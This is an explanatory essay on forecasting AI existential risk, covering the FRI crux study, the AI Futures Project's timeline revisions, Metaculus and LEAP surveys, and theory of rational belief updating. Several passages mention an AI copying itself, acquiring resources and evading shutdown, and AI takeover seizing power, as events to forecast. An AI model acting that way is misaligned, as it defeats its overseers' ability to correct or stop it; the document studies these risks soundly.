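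By 2030 the forecasts will be eight years old, and nobody has been able to revise them since October 2022. They are therefore a purer test of judgment than scores on a platform where members can update their forecasts on the news until a question closes. The Institute plans to check whether people who were accurate up to 2024 are also accurate up to 2030, and whether those who do well over the longer period hold different views on extinction. If accuracy over two years does not predict accuracy over eight, there will be little reason to expect it to predict accuracy up to 2100. Even if it does, the Institute will still need questions on which worried and unworried people give different answers.

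## Sceptics and worried experts look for questions that would change their minds

Worried and unworried participants gave much the same answers to the tournament's short-range questions, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people on both sides to come up with better ones. They were looking for cruxes, nearer questions whose answers would change someone's view on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nearly all the cruxes had to resolve by 2030.

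### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The Institute chose eleven sceptics from XPT participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the Institute expected them to put the probability above 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

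Critics of the XPT had blamed its results on too little contact between the groups. This time the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. They argued on a forum and, every two weeks, met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well.

Both groups still hardly changed their estimates. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, attributed this to the growing public and political response to AI after GPT-4's release. So the arguments themselves probably had even less effect than the medians suggest.

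### How to measure a crux

Measuring a crux takes three numbers from each person: the chance of the nearer event, the chance of catastrophe if it happens, and the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't follows from these numbers, because the weighted average of her two later beliefs must equal her belief today:

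0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

If the average came to 25%, Alice would expect the evidence to raise her estimate, so she should raise it now. One sceptic noticed that they were breaking this rule. They saw about a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, so they multiplied the forecast by ten. The rule can also help test whether a forecaster's past revisions were rational.

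Alice's expected change is the size of each move, weighted by its probability:

0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 percentage points

Rosenberg and colleagues used the log score instead of percentage points, which make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% look trivial although it doubles the risk. Learning the answer to this crux would improve Alice's expected log score by about 0.01, while learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would improve it by 0.5. The crux therefore provides about 2% of the improvement that certainty would, which makes it a good crux by the study's standards.

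The averaging rule also means that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher.

### The best cruxes and the worst

The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas. Participants then spent up to ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the expected change in disagreement for the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant.

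| Event by 2030 | Chance, worried group | Chance, sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | −5.4% |
| A robot assembles a complicated model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | −2.8% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are in a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | −2.1% |
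| The computing needed for a top benchmark score falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | −1.4% |
| The US adopts at least 4 of 12 AI policies that Muehlhauser proposed | 65% | 15% | +7.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | +10.3% |

For the METR question, the median pair was a sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, at 0.2%, and a worried participant they call Yael, at 22.9%. Blake would barely move either way. Yael would go to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and to 19.4% if it did not, so the gap of 22.7 points would either widen to about 30 or narrow to about 19. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Using a compromise of 22%, the researchers expected the gap to shrink by about 1.2 points. (They measured disagreement with log scores. A plain average of the two possible gaps gives about 1 point.)

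All of this narrowing comes from the disagreement about how likely the finding is. By Yael's own probabilities, the average later gap is still 22.7 points, because the beliefs she might hold later average out to her current one. The average gap also stays the same for any crux that two people consider equally likely, unless the answer would reverse which of them is more worried. So a near-term question can be expected to bring people closer, in percentage points, only if they already forecast it differently.

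The safety researchers' question would widen the gap because the answer would change the worried group's beliefs but not the median sceptic's. It was the worried group's most informative question resolving by 2030. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. Each group would be moved most by the views of people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants expect such people to change their minds only for good reasons.

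The median member of either group would not change their mind because of several popular topics, including American economic growth above 4% a year and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release.

### Where the disagreement lay

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy the most powerful systems.

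The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low average well-being.

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to the sceptics' belief that there is a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. But much of their agreement with the worried experts comes from including milder outcomes. Even for the period before 2100, the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of about five when milder outcomes are included, compared with more than 150 for existential catastrophe alone.

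The definition of existential catastrophe was narrow, covering only extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from an AI takeover, because AI systems might seize nearly all power and resources while the economy booms and many people stay alive. The Institute replied that it had struggled to write workable criteria for such outcomes. It had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, and the two groups' medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%. That question doesn't fully address Greenblatt's objection, because some of the takeovers he expects would kill far fewer people.

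These disagreements came partly from different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants began from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one, humans, arrived. Both sides also argued from long chains of events. Sceptics said that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, and worried participants said that many things must go right for it to survive. With five independent steps that each have a 50% chance, the risk is about 3% if all five are needed for disaster and about 97% if all five are needed for safety. Forecasters would not learn which chain to use by practising estimates of each step.

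### Do small shifts add up?

If the best near-term question would close only a twentieth of the gap, forecasting near-term questions well can correct little of whatever error causes the gap. Halving the gap would take thirteen independent cruxes as good as the METR question, but the study found only one that good, and the cruxes are not independent. An AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown is also more likely to write better AI software without being asked, so the second discovery would add less than the first.

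A better reply is that an expected change can be small because someone thinks a large change is unlikely. The median sceptic gave METR only a 1% chance of finding the three abilities, but would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if it did. The median sceptic can expect to learn about 120 times as much from the question if we use the worried group's probabilities instead of the sceptics' own. Finding the abilities would also favour the worried group's forecast over the sceptics' by 25 to 1, while not finding them would favour the sceptics' by only about 1.3 to 1. One side could therefore learn a great deal from scored questions if it is badly wrong about the next few years. Even then, a sceptic's estimate of 1% would be far below the worried group's.

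People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds, and the 5% figure depends on those judgements. Worried participants often expected particular AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because governments had begun to pay attention. Participants also estimated the risk if AI caused two disasters of increasing size. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said these would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than the estimate if the disasters did not happen.

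The participants were also few, and the Institute had picked them because they disagreed. One commenter on the summary took the sceptics' failure to change their minds as a sign that the case for high risk is weak. Another, who had taken part, replied that the sceptics had been selected for their scepticism. More than half of the XPT's superforecasters were below the 1% limit, so this selection was less strict than it sounds. A bigger problem with the sample is that it lacked people with views between the two camps, who might be easier to persuade.

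Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what people would believe if several cruxes came true together. The Institute's Conditional Trees project takes up chains of this kind, using AI experts' forecasts to build a branching set of questions that is as informative as possible about AI risk. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% gives METR's finding a 30% chance. If it doesn't come, she will go to 15.7%. If it does, she asks whether governments will then restrict such systems, and gives that a 50% chance. With restrictions her estimate is 10%, and without them 50%. The branches still average to her present belief:

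0.7 × 15.7% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.15 × 50% = 20%

METR's finding alone would take her only to 30%, so the second question shows a much larger possible change than the first. But each yes/no question doubles the number of branches. Ten questions produce 1,024 possible endings, each needing its own estimate of catastrophe, and only one of them will happen. Scores can test the probabilities along the path that occurs, but not the estimates of extinction at the ends.

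### One crux has already come true

Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, but one event on the list has clearly happened. Participants had forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a group of famous mathematical problems, including Navier–Stokes. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers, not the Clay Institute, makes the final decision on this question.

The sceptics had given this breakthrough a 20% chance and the worried group 10%, so the outcome favours the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1. Although it was one of the most striking AI achievements in the questions, it should barely change the disagreement about whether AI will destroy humanity. According to their answers in 2023, the median sceptic would put that risk at 0.12% with such a breakthrough and 0.10% without one, and the median worried participant would put it at 20% with one and 24% without.

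Another crux is whether an AI will forecast better in 2030 than a team of ten superforecasters. The sceptics gave this a 19% chance and the worried group 33%. A "yes" would double the median sceptic's estimate of existential risk from AI, to 0.2%. That outcome looks closer since an AI won the Metaculus Cup, although the platform's professional forecasters are still ahead of AI.

The METR question may be harder to settle than its wording suggests. The judges might count an AI that keeps spare copies running as evading shutdown, or they might require it to break into guarded computing centres. One sceptic pointed out that an AI could pass with very weak forms of all three abilities. If the answer is a bare "yes", sceptics may say this is not what they had in mind when they promised to raise their estimates tenfold.

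## Revising AI forecasts in public: the AI Futures Project and others

Most participants in the Institute's studies changed their forecasts little. Members of the AI Futures Project, the small research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, have revised their published forecasts several times, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. They forecast when AI will reach certain abilities, not extinction itself. These dates matter a great deal to their view of existential risk from AI because they expect humanity to be at risk of losing control at about that point.

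### Four milestones and two kinds of date

The group uses several milestones, which newspapers have often confused. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines the first below, and the others come from the group's later updates.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
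| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks |

The group usually means the last of these when it writes about artificial general intelligence.

The most likely year for a milestone can also be years earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the milestone arrives in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 13% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2029.

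Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's pace was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the group kept 2027 in the title because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians, and the post suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

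### Later, then earlier

The table shows the two main authors' medians, grouped by milestone so that each date can be compared with another for the same thing.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-expert-dominating AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Automated Coder | Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
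| | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Only about seven months of that delay came from measured progress being slower than predicted under the old settings. The largest part, about two years, came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. The old model left out diminishing returns to research and had a bug that exaggerated this speed-up.

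Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes. In April 2025 the old model's output for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to have faults he had not found.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the December revision as a delay of about three years. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with the new model's output and had attributed to Kokotajlo dates that used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half, so The Independent's figure was about right, though it had compared the wrong numbers.

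In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) again moved their forecasts for an Automated Coder earlier. They cited METR's improved version of its time-horizon test and new models that continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They also cited the rapid growth in sales of Anthropic's coding agent, and that some researchers at AI companies were standing by their predictions of early automation.

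Part of this change came from Kokotajlo's judgment. He had thought that an Automated Coder must be able to complete tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Three years is about 1.6 doublings longer than one year, so if task length doubled steadily every four months, this judgment alone would bring his date forward by about six months, a third of the total change.

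In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had not changed much. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range was far wider, from June 2027 to October 2070.

They had added two methods to the one based on time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. If the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, it must rise from 1 to 19, which takes

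log₂ 19 × 5 = 21 months

and gives a date in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo chose the slower rate partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, so in this calculation his respect for two colleagues was worth about six months.

The AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people had chosen the settings for all three, and the group acknowledged that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. From August, the forecasts assumed that progress would go as fast as technically feasible. Some members had already been assuming this, although the group's documentation had implied otherwise, so part of any change since April may come from clarifying the question.

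The November revision was much larger. METR had examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

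All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for the new dates, which they also supported with several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027. The median was February 2027 in the simulations from their August model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and later in those that also had a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

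The biggest correction in the December revision lowered the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The size of that speed-up then surprised the group. If METR's estimate is right, the corrected model was further from the truth on this important quantity than the faulty one, although the bug was real and worth fixing. METR's estimate is also uncertain. Its lower end would have been much less surprising under the August model, and someone who trusted that model should attribute part of the surprise to measurement error.

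### Was the November revision months late?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in the newsletter thezvi, agreed with the direction of the change but thought much of it should have come months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that people who made major revisions because of METR's report were probably wise to do so, but must have been mistaken before. AI companies had been describing the acceleration in AI R&D for some time. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz had already revised his view, so the report changed it only slightly.

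"What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asked. The question is a fair test, because someone who expects a report to be alarming should become alarmed before reading it. But in August the group had given such a result less than a 4% chance, so it was not putting off its response to a result it had foreseen. Its mistake was in the August forecast, and perhaps in giving too little weight to Anthropic's October estimate. Greenblatt had also expected less, forecasting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

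Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now overreacting, so in his view the group had first revised its forecasts too little and then somewhat too much. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much less ability on messy real work than METR's tests suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. This weakens forecasts based on time horizons. It challenges METR's November estimate less, because that estimate concerned the pace of progress at Anthropic, which had published little comparable data.

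### Slower-moving crowds

Since August 2020, Metaculus has asked forecasters when a company or laboratory will announce the first general AI system. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the question's definition too strict because it includes robotic abilities. The Metaculus dates can be compared with one another but not directly with the AI Futures Project's.

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
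|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | |
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | |
| 2023 | October 2031 | |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the community's median date moved about 26 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The median has since stayed within about two years. The middle half of the forecast narrowed from almost 16 years in December 2024 to about eight and a half by mid-2026, as Metaculus members ruled out some of the earliest and latest dates.

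A change in a community's median forecast does not show how individuals changed their minds. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved 21 months earlier, although the number of forecasters rose only from 1,437 to 1,499. Because recent forecasts count for more, the 62 newcomers and a few existing forecasters who updated could have moved the median while most members left their forecasts unchanged.

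In mid-2026, a group of 168 forecasters on the platform also gave only a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after general AI arrives. Scoring gave them little reason to think hard about that number, but if they believe it, moving the arrival date forward by decades adds at most about one percentage point to their estimate of extinction within five years of arrival.

In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the matched participants,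 74% changed their answer by no more than one point, 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

Such small changes could be sensible, since nine months of news may be weak evidence about 2040. The large changes are more puzzling, because about 40 people moved up by more than a point and about 29 moved down over the same nine months, in which AI had generally progressed faster than the panel forecast. Some may have had good reasons for lowering their estimates, such as AI's small effects on the economy. Others had probably forgotten their first answer and gave a new one that differed by chance. If so, the modest average rise is clearer evidence of learning than most of the individual changes.

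### Small steps and excess movement

Research on ordinary forecasting questions gives some idea of what good revision looks like. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied more than 400,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less accurate ones tended either to confirm their original forecast or to make rare, large changes.

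Frequent updaters looked at more information and improved over time. Training improved accuracy at least partly by making people's changes smaller. People who made small changes were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better and left less to correct. So a forecaster who starts at 2% when the evidence supports 30% would gain nothing from making small changes too.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin offer a more general test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). The test compares how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty falls. If a forecaster gives probability p to "yes" on a yes/no question, the uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average.

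This follows from the averaging rule in Alice's example, by which the next belief, p₁, must average out to the present one, p₀. The expected squared change is therefore

E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)] = E[p₁²] − p₀²

which is the same. The result holds for every later change too, so the totals also match on average.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an event at 20%, then 50%, 20%, 50% and 20% again, and the event doesn't happen. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. The four changes of 30 points add 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, and the final drop from 20% to zero adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.40. The expected movement equals the forecaster's initial uncertainty, which was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the belief moved two and a half times as much as expected.

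One such path proves nothing. Imagine a rational forecaster whose news always comes in jumps of this size, so that a belief of 20% goes either to 50% or to zero, and a belief of 50% goes either to 20% or to certainty. The belief must rise from 20% with a probability of 0.4 and fall from 50% with a probability of 0.625, because otherwise the averages would be wrong. The whole path then has a probability of

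0.4 × 0.625 × 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.6 = 3.75%

Someone who forecasts hundreds of questions would occasionally follow this pattern, but if a third of their forecasts did, they would almost certainly be overreacting. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, they found that the forecasts moved too much on average.

Too little movement is also a warning sign. If a forecaster starts at 20% and always moves straight to the correct answer in five-point steps, their total movement is only 0.01 when the answer is "no" and 0.04 when it is "yes". Their average is about a tenth of what it should be, because each step makes the next one predictable. Good forecasters' small changes must therefore sometimes reverse direction.

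Kokotajlo's dates are not enough to show whether he fails this kind of test, although their reversal looks like a failure. His median for artificial general intelligence was 2027 in January 2025 and moved in steps to the end of 2030. By November 2026 he again expected the crucial developments in 2027. The test needs probabilities for a fixed event, such as an Automated Coder arriving before 2028, and a handful of revisions on one question could not distinguish overreaction from news that pointed in both directions. The group publishes its full probability curves, so other people will be able to run the test if the group keeps forecasting enough different things.

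The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to existential risk in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had long accepted arguments that AI could be dangerous, but felt them much more strongly once he could talk to systems like GPT-4. Many people can expect to become more worried when they see more powerful systems up close. If they think that greater worry will be justified, they should worry more now.

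Only the average expected change has to be zero, however. A forecaster at 5% may see a 90% chance that their estimate will rise to 5.5% and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.5%. The forecaster will probably become more worried, but has no reason to change the estimate today, because the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, average 5%.

Median dates can also move predictably even when forecasters make no mistake. If a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median stays about six and a half years away until the milestone arrives. Each year without it moves the median date a year later, which is balanced by the small chance that it arrives that year.

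Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast is harder to defend. He wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next revision to be in that direction, yet he left his median where the model put it. Even a rough adjustment would have been better than none, though he may have been unsure how much weight to give the information. In April 2026 he made his date for an Automated Coder about 18 months earlier. His published reasons were new test results and his own experience with the latest models, so the revision does not show whether the private information was correct.

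### What publicity does to a forecaster

All this criticism is possible because the AI Futures Project works openly. It has published a history of forecasts going back to 2018, with reasons for many of the changes. In July 2022, for example, Lifland moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2060 to 2050, citing how badly he and other forecasters had underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. This is a rare documented case in which errors on scored questions changed a long-range belief about AI. His median has since moved much earlier still, so by his own later judgment the 2022 change was too small.

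Social influence is a more worrying reason for some of the revisions. Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 and later recalled that this was partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had allowed for the possibility that people who work on AI safety are biased towards early dates. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were 31 years apart that year and three years apart in April 2025. By November 2026, their medians for a superhuman AI researcher were in the same year. The milestones differ a little, but the gap has clearly closed. This could be because they saw much of the same evidence and helped to build the same model. They also influenced each other, and the dates alone don't show how much of the agreement came from that.

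Having to answer to an audience improves people's thinking only under some conditions. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that people were most self-critical when they knew before forming an opinion that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. People who had already committed to a position tended to look for ways to defend it. A forecaster who has put a year in the title of a famous scenario, and whose readers mostly expect AI to arrive early, is closer to the second situation.

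Public revisions can also be misread. After the December revision, newspaper headlines treated an ordinary change in a median as a postponed prediction of doomsday. Members of the group also have an incentive to prefer early dates, because in November they were arguing for a pause in AI development, and an early date makes a pause look more urgent. They still published later dates in 2025. Quarterly updates help too, because a forecaster who must publish on schedule cannot stay silent when the evidence is embarrassing.

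Experiments on seeing other people's estimates have had mixed results. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and let them revise their answers several times. Only some of them saw the others' answers. Those students gave more similar answers and grew more confident, but their groups' combined answers did not become more accurate.

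In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker and colleagues found that exchanging estimates made a group's average more accurate when everyone had similar influence. People who were further from the truth tended to revise more, which pulled the average toward it. When one well-connected person had much more influence than the rest, the group was more likely to get worse. Discussion of AI timelines is probably more like the second case, since thousands of people read the AI Futures Project and each other's reactions to it.

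For the crowd, the loss of independence can matter more than any gain to individuals. Suppose 100 forecasters are each typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by only 2 points. If copying creates a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, the average will typically be wrong by

20 × √(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25) = 10 points

When Metaculus hides the community prediction at first, it discourages copying, and the first combined forecast contains more independent information. Members can still learn from the community prediction once it appears. A short blind period can do less for questions about when general AI will arrive, because anyone who follows the subject has been reading other people's dates for years.

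## Scoring smaller harms: the LEAP risk survey and the AIRO dashboard

A forecast of when general AI will arrive does not measure how much harm it will do, so the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect forecasts of harm at several levels of severity. These include an AI-related accident that kills 50 people, which could happen within a few years, a disaster that kills 100,000 people, a global catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and extinction. If extinction happened, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts. Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)* that smaller losses are worth forecasting because people can observe them and they may be informative about larger risks.

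### What LEAP's panel expects

LEAP's risk survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In one question, respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters agreed that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of very roughly 17% by 2031 and one in three by 2035.

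Superforecasters are therefore slightly more worried than experts about the smaller harm. They are less worried about a global catastrophe, according to insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The table compares LEAP's medians for an AI-caused catastrophe with the XPT medians that Hadshar reported for 2022.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
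| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2100, the experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice theirs in 2026. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the experts' median fell. That drop may reflect a change in who was surveyed rather than less worry among experts, since the XPT's figure comes from AI specialists, while LEAP's panel also includes economists and policy experts.

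The superforecasters' median for 2100 hardly rose, which is more surprising. AI had improved much faster than the XPT's superforecasters expected, and their answers after the tournament implied that an early arrival of general AI should raise their estimates several-fold.

An AI-caused catastrophe would also count as the smaller harm. Dividing the two probabilities therefore gives the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if the smaller harm happens by then:

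experts: 2% / 62% = 3.2%

superforecasters: 0.88% / 70% = 1.3%

These ratios of medians are rough, but they show that the groups disagree about how likely a harmful event is to be a catastrophe, or to be followed by one. Scoring forecasts of the smaller harm will do little to settle that disagreement. If the harm occurs, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 70/62, or 1.13, even though they are less worried about catastrophe.

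The division also shows how much the smaller event could raise an expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. An expert who learned only that the event had happened by 2050 could go from 2% to 3.2% at most, because the event was already likely. An event by 2031 would be less expected and could raise the estimate to about 13%, but only if every route to catastrophe involved an early accident.

Forecasters disagree more about the middle of the ladder. In a list of possible precursors of existential risk by Samotsvety (2024), one forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. The forecaster thought AI would cause a million deaths with a probability of 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it didn't, counting wars fought with AI. This gives

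0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

which is higher than LEAP's figure for 50 deaths over about the same period. Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be above 85%. The risks surely overlap, and losses from many incidents may add up to $100 billion where no single event does. Even so, the answer is hard to reconcile with LEAP's 17%, and by 2031 it should be clear which panel was closer.

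Some of LEAP's questions about harm will resolve sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The yearly totals give forecasters regular feedback, but they include a great deal of fraud that doesn't require AI.

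### How AIRO works

In September 2026 the Institute launched AIRO, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, on which AI models do the forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describe the method:

1. The Institute selects the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and takes only one model from each family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.
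2. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.
3. The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and the median of the four.

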